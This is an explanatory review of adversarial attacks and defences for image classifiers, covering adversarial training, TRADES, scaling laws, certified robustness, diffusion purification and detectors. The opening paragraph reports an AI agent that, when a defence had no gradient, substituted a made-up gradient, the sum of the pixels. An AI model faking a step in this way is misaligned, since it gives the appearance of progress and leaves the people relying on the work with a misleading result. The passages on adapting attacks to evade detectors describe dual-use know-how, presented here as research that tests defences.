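The researchers had the agents work in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defences to classify images in the required format and produced a gradient for 22. A single FGSM step worked on 13, and the final multi-step attack worked on 11. In one failure, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up gradient, the sum of the pixels, which was useless for finding an attack. When a defence masked its gradient, the agent never found the right fix. None of the models tested in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow.

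The low scores therefore partly reflect trouble with old code. A perfect score may also be impossible, because the collection includes at least one defence trained on attacked images in a similar way to the leading model on RobustBench. That model's accuracy falls from 93.68% on clean images to 73.71% under attack, so no known attack within the budget comes close to halving it. The results date from 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Even the early agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

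### What a pixel budget leaves out

Stickers, patches and missing logos all exceed an L∞ budget of 8/255, so high robust accuracy at this budget is a poor predictor of how well a classifier will handle them.

A model can also do well under one norm and badly under another. The table shows four CIFAR-10 models tested by Scionis and colleagues. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so a limit on it allows large changes to a few pixels. The last column gives the lowest of the three results, because an image that survives every attack must survive the most damaging kind.

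| Norm used in training | L1, ε = 12 | L2, ε = 0.5 | L∞, ε = 8/255 | Most that could survive all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 7.8% |
| L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 36.0% |

The first model is the best of the 20 under L∞, but an attacker using the L1 budget could mislead it on more than 90% of images. The models also differ in design and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training norm.

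Talluri describes a broader 2023 test in which Dai and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths against 16 models. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. That result depends on the maximum attack strength, since a large enough change can ruin any image.

Standard tests that limit how much an attacker can change an image's pixels can also make a system look weaker than it is in use, because someone holding a printed sign up to a car's camera has less knowledge and control than these tests assume. Robust accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so reading a 50 mph sign as 45 mph lowers the score as much as failing to recognise a stop sign.

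## Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training means attacking a classifier as it learns and training it on the altered inputs, labelled with the correct answers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced a version based on FGSM in 2014, Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, and the leading models on RobustBench still use it. It can raise a network's robust accuracy from zero to more than 70%. However, it takes much more computing, lowers clean accuracy, and protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training.

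### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each example with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) ~ D of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, D is the source of the examples and L is the loss. S is the set of allowed changes, for example every change with an L∞ norm of at most 8/255. The attacker tries to solve the maximisation inside the brackets, while the trainer tries to solve the minimisation outside them. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

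If the loss were close to zero for every change in S, no allowed attack could succeed. Real training doesn't achieve this, because PGD finds a high loss but not provably the highest. A low loss on the training images also doesn't ensure a low loss on new ones.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, use typical settings, with which one training step goes as follows:

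1. Take a batch of 128 training images.
2. Run 10 steps of PGD on each image against the network's current weights, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that loss, discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch.

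The attack has to start afresh for every batch, because images that misled the old weights may not mislead the new ones.

Adversarial training changes what the network learns. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, and a positive weighted sum means "cat". The weights are (2, 2) and a picture of a cat is (0.5, 0.1), so it scores 1.2. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.4 changes the picture to (0.1, −0.3), which scores −0.4 and gets the label "dog". Training a linear classifier on a cat picture moves its weights in the direction of the picture's numbers. If one update adds those numbers to the weights, ordinary training produces weights of (2.5, 2.1), while adversarial training, which uses the altered picture, produces (2.1, 1.7).

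| Score of the cat picture | Before the update | After ordinary training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.22 |
| Under the worst attack | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.30 |

Adversarial training lowers the second weight because the attacker can reverse the sign of the second number. It improves the score under attack five times as much as ordinary training does, but hardly improves the score on the unaltered picture.

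Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. A decision boundary that keeps a safe distance from every training image can be much more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

### The cost of the attack steps

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure training compute in forward passes, in which the network computes its scores for an image. An ordinary training step takes about three, one for the scores and the equivalent of two for the gradient. Each PGD attack step takes about two, because it needs the gradient with respect to the image only. A training step with K attack steps therefore takes about (3 + 2K)/3 times as much compute as an ordinary one, which is 1.7 times for one attack step and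 7.7 times for ten. TRADES, the popular variant described below, also processes the unaltered images, which brings the compute with ten attack steps to about nine times that of ordinary training.

Training with a single FGSM step takes much less computation but can fail abruptly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained this way had 74.72% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255. At 12/255 their robust accuracy was zero, although they still labelled 80.23% of ordinary images correctly. Such a network has learned to withstand the one-step attack without becoming robust, and its accuracy on ordinary images does not reveal this. Two modified one-step methods kept 30% to 32% robust accuracy at 12/255, so a single step can be enough if the method prevents this failure.

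### TRADES and the balance it sets

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019 to let the trainer choose between clean and robust accuracy. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · d(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output for the original image and f(x′) is its output for an attacked copy. The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, d measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the attack chooses x′ to make d as large as it can. The constant β sets how much weight this difference gets.

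Suppose network A has an ordinary loss of 0.2 and a difference of 0.3, while network B has an ordinary loss of 0.5 and a difference of 0.2. With β = 1, the totals are 0.5 and 0.7, so training favours A, which is better on ordinary images. With β = 6, the totals are 2.0 and 1.7, so training favours B, whose predictions change less under attack.

A higher β in TRADES doesn't always increase robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same network with several values. Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 94.35% and raised robust accuracy only from 71.22% to 71.31%. At β = 6, both were lower, at 93.07% and 70.69%. Earlier work on a different kind of network had found that 5 was best, so trainers have to tune β for each design. They also have to test the network with other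 attacks besides PGD, since TRADES sometimes produces a network that masks its gradients.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table shows some of the main advances recorded by RobustBench for L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255 or very close to it. A WideResNet is a standard kind of image network, and the two numbers after the name give its depth and width.

| Year | Advance | Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
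|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Larger network, tuned training | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | Synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better image generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
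| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last of these still ranked first in the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues have since reported 74.97% accuracy in their own AutoAttack test, though another table in their paper gives 74.94%. They reported 95.76% clean accuracy. The leaderboard doesn't list their model, which is a vision transformer, a design that splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other.

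Gains measured with weaker attacks can shrink considerably under stronger ones. Gonçalves and colleagues add a small component that rescales a network's internal signals. With 20-step PGD, it seems to raise a small network's robust accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rises from 44.28% to 47.28%, a gain about two thirds smaller.

### What synthetic images, model size and compute contributed

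More data made the largest difference to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. In 2020, one team's WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.87% robust accuracy when trained with additional real photographs and 57.14% without them. A year later, some of the same researchers slightly exceeded the higher figure using synthetic images instead of the extra photographs. This fits the theory that robustness takes many more examples to learn than ordinary accuracy does.

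Wu and colleagues tested the effect of synthetic images by changing only their share of the training data. Their smaller transformer had 56.85% robust accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 images alone, 73.77% when 90% of the images were synthetic, and 73.56% when all of them were. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to over 94%. The robust figures come from 40-step PGD, and AutoAttack would probably give slightly lower ones. The effect may be smaller for other designs, because transformers overfit small datasets especially badly.

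The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. The 2023 model used half as many as the 2021 model with the same network design, but its generator produced images closer to real ones, and it scored 4.6 percentage points higher. Other training details may account for part of the difference.

Model size has had a smaller effect. The 2021 team trained three networks with 100 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for a small ResNet, 63.38% for a WideResNet with 36 million weights and 66.10% for one with 267 million. Wu and colleagues found that increasing their transformer from 85 million to 302 million weights raised its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%, while training the smaller version for three times as long raised it to 72.52%. The record accuracy needed both the larger network and five times the original training time.

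Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images for the amount of computing they used. A network less than a third the size of the 2023 model, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59%. They then used more computing for their 73.71% model, which they trained on 500 million images, some of them more than once.

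### The scaling law

To predict how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities. They fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For synthetic images of perfect quality, it is

loss = 0.48 + 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23

where N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The last two terms shrink slowly. Halving the second takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the third takes about 20 times as many images. Training cost grows in proportion to N × D, so halving both takes about 370 times as much computing.

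The first term never shrinks. Another fitted formula converts loss into accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that even with unlimited computing, accuracy would reach only about 90%, at a loss of 0.48. With one of the best generators they used, the minimum loss is 0.56 and the limit falls to about 84%. They estimate that matching human performance would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their record model. Running that many operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

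These limits are much less certain than the slow improvement within the range they tested. The highest robust accuracy they measured was about 74%, so a limit of 90% holds only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. A second formula they fitted has a constant of 0.52, which gives a limit of about 87%. The law also describes one family of networks on one dataset, and a better training method or design could change it.

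### When people fail too

The 90% limit might exist because some attacked images no longer match their labels. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack and asked three members of their own team to classify them. They also used GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images. The people had no time limit and marked each answer as high or low confidence.

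The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, a far lower share than for the unaltered versions, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people would also correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers, human or machine, labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had added recognisable features of another animal or object. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% and people's is an estimated 96.46%.

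This affects what the benchmark measures, because an adversarial example is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, and a budget of 8/255 evidently doesn't ensure that on such small pictures. Training can have the same problem. In one case, the 10-step attack used in training changed a picture of a horse into one that could pass for a dog, and training would then teach the network to call it a horse.

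The close match between the two figures of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human figure comes from only three people on one research team. The attack also targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do if someone could craft images against them. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which images crafted against more robust networks misled people more often. If that finding holds, the share of invalid images could change as networks improve.

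### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually give the models' clean accuracy without comparing it with that of an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models listed on RobustBench. It compares each with the best ordinary model for the same dataset and, for all but two, with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

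| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to matched ordinary model | Gap for exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |

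The matched comparison is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy, but it is rough. Of the 184 matches, 94 use a related design because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary model with the exact design. Bunzel took the figures for ordinary models from published papers and software collections, so training data and methods differ too. Many leading robust models learned from millions of synthetic images, which might also have improved an ordinary model. If so, adversarial training reduced those models' ordinary accuracy by more than the comparison shows.

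Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attackers strike. RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The average robust model in the second row has 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 12% of the inputs. For Bartoldson and colleagues' model, the threshold is about 1.5% compared with the same ordinary network, or about 7% compared with the best ordinary model, which has 99.5% accuracy. The loss could be justified at a much lower attack rate if each successful attack does great damage.

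Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Bunzel cites theoretical work by Tsipras and colleagues that treats it as inherent. One reason may be that a network loses some accuracy when it gives up the non-robust features described earlier, which are fragile but informative. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, argue that part of the loss comes from the training method. They picked out training images so close to a boundary that a change of 0.8/255 could mislead the network. Weakening the attacks on these images hardly affected the network's robustness, and weakening them by a suitable amount improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images made the network much less robust.

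The leaderboard's history also suggests that some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. The average for new CIFAR-10 L∞ entries rose from 86.99% in 2019 to 91.42% in 2024. However, the ten most robust entries average 93.65%, which is still 5.85 points below the best ordinary model.

### Attacks that training leaves out

The min-max formula covers only the changes in S, so minimising it need not reduce the loss for any others. L∞ training prepares a network for small changes to every pixel but not for large changes to a few. This would explain why the best L∞ model in Scionis and colleagues' tests did so badly under L1. Talluri reports that testing ten of RobustBench's L∞ models under several norms exposed failures that testing under a single norm had missed. Training on several norms at once gives more even protection but usually falls short of the best result under each one.

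Defending against larger perturbation budgets is also difficult. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small CIFAR-10 network trained with 10-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Random guessing without an attack would score 10%. Some of this decline may be unavoidable, since larger changes are more likely to alter what a picture shows.

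Training on a fixed set of attacks protects even more narrowly than the min-max method, because the attacker can adapt while the examples stay the same. Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a classifier for quantum computers, which make frequent errors. The classifier was a decoder, a program that uses repeated measurements to work out whether an error has corrupted the stored information. It read eight bits per run, from four locations measured twice, and answered "error" or "no error". The data came from 50,000 runs of a Google experiment.

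Ikeda trained a second program, by trial and error, to change the decoder's answer from "no error" to "error" by flipping as few bits as possible. It succeeded on 91.2% of 9,206 test cases and needed an average of 1.02 flips. Nearly all its successes came from flipping the same bit, the final measurement at one location. He then retrained the decoder on the altered inputs, labelled "no error", and the same program's success rate fell to 16.2%.

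When Ikeda trained a new attacker against the improved decoder, it found another weak point, the final measurement at a different location. He doesn't report the new attacker's overall success rate, so the 16.2% shows only how well the decoder resists an attacker that hasn't adapted to it.

The decoder's accuracy on ordinary data also fell, from about 96% to 94.5%. This loss is larger than it seems, because 92% of the runs had no error, so a decoder that always answered "no error" would score 92%. Some flips probably also changed the right answer, since a flipped bit can produce a pattern that a real error would cause. Eight bits allow only 256 possible inputs, so Ikeda could have found every one-bit weakness without training an attacker, by flipping each bit of each input in turn, 2,048 flips in all. This wouldn't work for photographs, because there are too many possible images to test.

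## Guarantees, input checks and system design

Attacks can reveal a classifier's failures but cannot prove that it is safe. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier's label for a particular input will stay the same under any change within a stated distance, called the certified radius. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. Other defences clean or screen inputs without changing the classifier. Designers can also limit the harm a wrong label causes.

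### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any "base" classifier into one that comes with certificates:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to every number in each copy.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy.
3. Return the most common label, or abstain if the vote is too close.
4. To certify the label, use the votes to calculate p, a cautious estimate of the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.

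The certified radius, measured by the L2 norm, is then at least

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The formula describes the worst case. An attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. Suppose 99% of the original cloud gets the label "cat". The base classifier that would lose this majority soonest has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with 1% of the cloud beyond it. That boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. The attacker has to move the centre that far before half the copies cross. With any other base classifier, the attacker has to move it at least as far, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's internal workings.

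A radius of 1.16 does not cover the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces an L2 change of (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74. Successful L∞ attacks usually change most values by nearly the full 8/255, which puts them outside the certified ball. The certificate covers all L∞ changes only up to about 5/255. To reach a radius of 1.74 with the same noise, p would have to be about 0.99975, so that at most one noisy copy in 4,000 got another label. The certificate also covers changing a single colour value from 0 to 1, which exceeds the L∞ budget.

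The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet photographs. An L2 change of 1.0 is enough to shift 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at a radius of 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at a radius of 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 19% at a radius of 2.0, and 12% at 3.0 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, even for a base classifier trained on noisy images.

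Certifying a large radius also requires classifying many noisy copies of the input. With σ = 0.5, even if every copy gets the same label, 100 copies can certify a radius of only 0.75, and 100,000 can certify 1.91. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Producing a label without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

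### Following bounds through a network

Interval bound propagation proves robustness without random noise. It replaces each input number with the range an attacker could move it through, then calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer through the network. If the correct label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest possible score, no allowed change to the input can alter the predicted label.

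In a simple example, a classifier receives a picture with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1. Its first layer computes h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂, and the classifier labels the picture "cat" if h₁ − h₂ is positive.

| L∞ budget | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Calculated range of h₁ − h₂ | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.25 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

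At a budget of 0.05, the method proves that the label stays "cat". At 0.10 the label still stays "cat", but the method fails to prove it because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. No single input gives both, since the lowest h₁ needs x₁ = 0.5 and the highest h₂ needs x₁ = 0.7. Such errors grow with every layer. Exact methods avoid them but can take exponentially long, so current verification software uses approximate bounds where it can and splits the remaining cases into smaller ones.

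Ordinary adversarial training does little to make a network's robustness provable. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks and measured 41.99% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

Certified training therefore includes the bounds in the loss. PGD finds a loss that an attacker can definitely cause, so it underestimates the worst case, while interval bounds overestimate it. Training on the bounds alone makes networks easy to certify but inaccurate. Recent methods mix the two:

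loss = (1 − α) · loss on attacked images + α · loss calculated from the bounds

In AD-CERT, the version by Melis and colleagues, the first part rewards the network for matching the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. They tried values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet. As α was lowered, clean accuracy rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Training with tighter bounds than these simple intervals tends to produce worse networks, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise.

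The table gives the best results in their comparison. CC-DIST is an earlier method that uses a teacher, and SortNet is a specialised network whose output cannot change by more than its input does.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
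| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-DIST | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.78% | 27.88% |

At 8/255, the certified figures are far below the 73.71% robust accuracy of RobustBench's leading model, but new attacks could lower that figure and cannot lower a certified one. AutoAttack reduced the AD-CERT network's accuracy to 36.69%, and its certified accuracy is 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy on these images lies between the two. For the teacher, only an upper bound of 41.99% is known.

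### Whether certificates amount to security

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates do not yet make deployed systems secure and may give users false confidence. Their main point is that a certificate applies to whatever label the classifier gives, right or wrong. A classifier that always answered "cat" would get a certificate for every picture. An adversarial example can also get one if the attacker has pushed it well past the decision boundary. Researchers who measure certified accuracy know the correct labels, but the operator of a deployed system doesn't.

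An operator can still learn something from a certificate if the attack is limited in size. Suppose the attacker's change has an L2 norm of at most 0.5 and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 1. The original image lies inside that radius, so it would have received the same label and the attack has changed nothing. If an adversarial example has a certified radius larger than the assumed limit, then either the classifier already had the original wrong or the attacker exceeded the limit, which nobody can enforce on a real attacker.

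Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can switch to a kind of change the proof doesn't cover, such as rotating the picture. Certificates may help an attacker who can see them, because they show where not to look for adversarial examples. The paper recommends giving certificates only to trusted users.

Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that an incomplete guarantee still improves security and that researchers write for specialists who understand its limits. They accept that certificates can bring some improvement, but they expect the word "guarantee" to mislead non-specialists, who may then neglect other protection. They support this prediction mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with a study of people who use certificates. Whether or not they are right, an L2 or L∞ certificate of the usual size provides no protection against a sticker or a missing logo, though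 the masking defence described earlier can certify against patches of limited size.

### Cleaning inputs with a diffusion model

Purification tries to remove the attacker's change before the classifier receives the image. The best-known version, DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022), uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. DiffPure first mixes the image with random noise:

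noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the attacker's change, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The owner doesn't have to retrain the classifier or know the kind of attack in advance.

Suppose a is 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 before mixing. Mixing shrinks a change of 8/255 in one number to about 0.03, well below the added noise's standard deviation of 0.32. But a crafted change adds up across the image. If it moves all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by that amount, its L2 norm after shrinking is 1.65, while the noise along that direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The noise alone doesn't hide the attack, so the diffusion model has to remove the change. More noise would hide more of the attack but would also destroy more of the picture. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that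 clean accuracy fell as noise increased, while purifiers that add little noise were easier to attack because their gradients are easier to compute.

An adaptive attacker has to compute the gradient through dozens of denoising steps and average it over many random draws. Early tests simplified this calculation. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared several attacks on DiffPure, including one that Lee and Kim published in 2023. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. DiffPure labels about 90% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

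| Attack | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues' original test | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | 45.83% |

BPDA computes the gradient as though the purifier returned the image unchanged. That is roughly true of mild filters, but according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), diffusion purifiers alter even clean images too much for this approximation to work. Li and colleagues instead computed the full gradient and attacked 512 images, using 200 steps of PGD with 20 random draws per step. Doubling the steps or the draws made no real difference, which suggests this attack had reached its limit. Their own purifier, trained to remove adversarial changes as well as noise, was on average 4.4 percentage points more robust than DiffPure.

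Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance, and concludes that they mainly evade the attack instead of removing it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 16.8% accuracy in such a test. A real attacker would not normally know the random numbers, so this figure understates robustness in use, but it suggests that the diffusion model removes little of a well-aimed change.

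All these figures are less reliable because the attacks take so much computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) used about 2,000 GPU-hours on one approach to attacking a diffusion purifier, then stopped. It had more success with a weakened nine-step purifier, whose gradient could be computed in full, and cut its estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1% on 64 images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web pages, running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 percentage points, but the test used only 20 pages and the uncertainty range is 2.5 to 30 points.

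Papers on newer purifiers report much better results. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeatedly adjusts the image towards a target that combines denoised versions made at several noise levels. The basic version, with two noise levels, reached 88.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that used an approximate gradient, and 71.09% on 128 images under AutoAttack with the full purification process. Adding a model of what attackers' changes look like raised the second figure to 87.50%, well above RobustBench's leading model. That would be a major advance if confirmed, but the inventors ran the test themselves on 128 images, and DiffPure lost more than a third of its claimed robustness once others tested it. *CLIPure* (2025), which covers a different purifier, acknowledges that a break in the gradient calculation had made attacks ineffective and hidden that purifier's weakness.

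Wesego and Rooshenas also tried DiffBreak, an attack from 2025 that makes smooth, broad changes to an image instead of limiting how much each pixel changes. Tested on 64 images at a time, a version of DiffPure scored 0% against it and their own stronger purifier scored 90.10%. Smooth changes resemble the natural variation in photographs, which a diffusion model learns to preserve.

### Detecting suspicious inputs

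A detector rejects inputs that look manipulated and passes the rest to the classifier. In the 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the published detectors they studied by changing the attack's objective to account for the detector. Each detector had appeared to separate adversarial examples from ordinary images, a task that seems easier than labelling the altered images correctly.

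Adapting an attack to evade a detector is simple in principle. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when its score is above 0. An image crafted without regard to the detector might score 3 and be easily caught. The attacker can instead add the detector's score to the quantity being minimised, follow the detector's gradient as well as the classifier's, and stop only when the classifier's label is wrong and the detector's score is below 0. This may take a larger change to the image.

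Some recent systems use detection to decide how strongly to purify an input. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies this to classifiers that distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. Strong purification can erase the traces that such a classifier needs, so it makes sense to reserve it for suspicious recordings. The researchers tested against an adaptive attacker, but they used BPDA because the full gradient required too much computation. They also left one rival purifier out of that test because of its computational demands. If diffusion purifiers for sound behave like those for images, BPDA makes this a weak test.

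False alarms limit a detector's usefulness even when attackers don't adapt to it. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it will catch 90 attacks and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real.

### Combining models

Another idea is to have several models vote, in the hope that a change which misleads one will not mislead the rest. This helps only to the extent that their gradients differ. Suppose the "cat" score has the gradient (3, −1) in one model and (−1, 3) in another, and an attacker can change each of two pixels by 0.1. The attacker can lower either score by 0.4, but can lower both equally by only 0.2, by darkening both pixels. If the gradients were (3, 1) and (1, 3) instead, darkening both pixels would lower both scores by 0.4, and the second model would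 add no protection.

Models trained on the same data tend to have similar gradients. An attacker who knows all the models can also attack their average score directly. Some of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 combined several models.

Randomness can make a single network behave like a collection of slightly different ones. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) start their network's internal units in a random state each time it runs. The network had 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.63% robust accuracy under a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws. But when they transferred a PGD attack from an ordinary network, accuracy fell to 70.59%. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the 76.63% figure overstates the network's robustness by at least six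 points. They accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

They present the 76.63% as an improvement on the 71.29% originally claimed for DiffPure, which Li and colleagues later measured at 45.83%. Their defence also depends on a narrow range of settings. Giving each internal unit four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%.

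### Limiting what a wrong label can do

Since every defence lets some attacks through, the designer also has to decide what happens after a mistake. Cullen and colleagues describe an organisation's security as a combination of rules, automatic screening and human operators, and ask how a certificate should inform the other parts. In their view, the only reliable signal certification can currently give is that an input has no certificate. A system could send such inputs for a stricter check.

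A second sensor is one such check. If an attack misleads a camera 30% of the time and an unrelated fault affects the lidar 10% of the time, both will be wrong in 3% of cases. This calculation fails if the attacker can target both sensors, or if the system gives one too little weight, as in the lidar attacks described earlier. The designer must also decide what the system does when the sensors disagree. Slowing down is usually safer for a car than trusting either sensor, but it lets an attacker who can only cause disagreement slow the car at will.

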